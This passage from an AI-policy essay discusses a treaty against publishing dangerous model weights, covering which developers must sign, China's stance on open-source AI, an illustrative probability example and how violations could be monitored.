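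The objection is therefore right about China today but too strong as a general rule. A country can undo the agreement only if it has a developer that can train a model near the frontier and is willing to release its weights, and most countries have no such developer. If the United States and China both joined, the lag would depend on a few companies elsewhere and on how quickly training costs fell.

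An agreement that only some developers sign helps least when the others routinely publish their weights. Suppose ten developers could each train a dangerous model, and each has an independent 10% chance of publishing it within a year. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. An agreement that bound nine of them would reduce it to 10%. But if the tenth were a company like Moonshot, whose business depends on publishing, the chance would be close to 100% whether or not the other nine signed. These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate why it matters more which developers sign than how many.

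China's reasons for joining would have to outweigh what it gains from openness. President Xi Jinping praised open-source AI as a "historic opportunity" in July, just after 29 countries founded an organisation in Shanghai to cooperate on AI. But the commerce ministry also says it wants to keep dangerous technology from terrorists and other hostile groups, who could attack Chinese power stations as easily as American ones. China and America are most likely to agree on a short list of capabilities that neither government wants such groups to have.

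A treaty against publishing dangerous weights would be unusually easy to monitor in one respect, because a country can't publish a model secretly the way it can hide a training run. Everyone would notice a violation the same day, but by then it would be too late to reverse it. The country responsible could also claim that somebody had stolen the weights, and the other members might never find out whether this was true. The treaty would therefore have to require members to protect unpublished weights and to test each model while its developer could still keep it closed.
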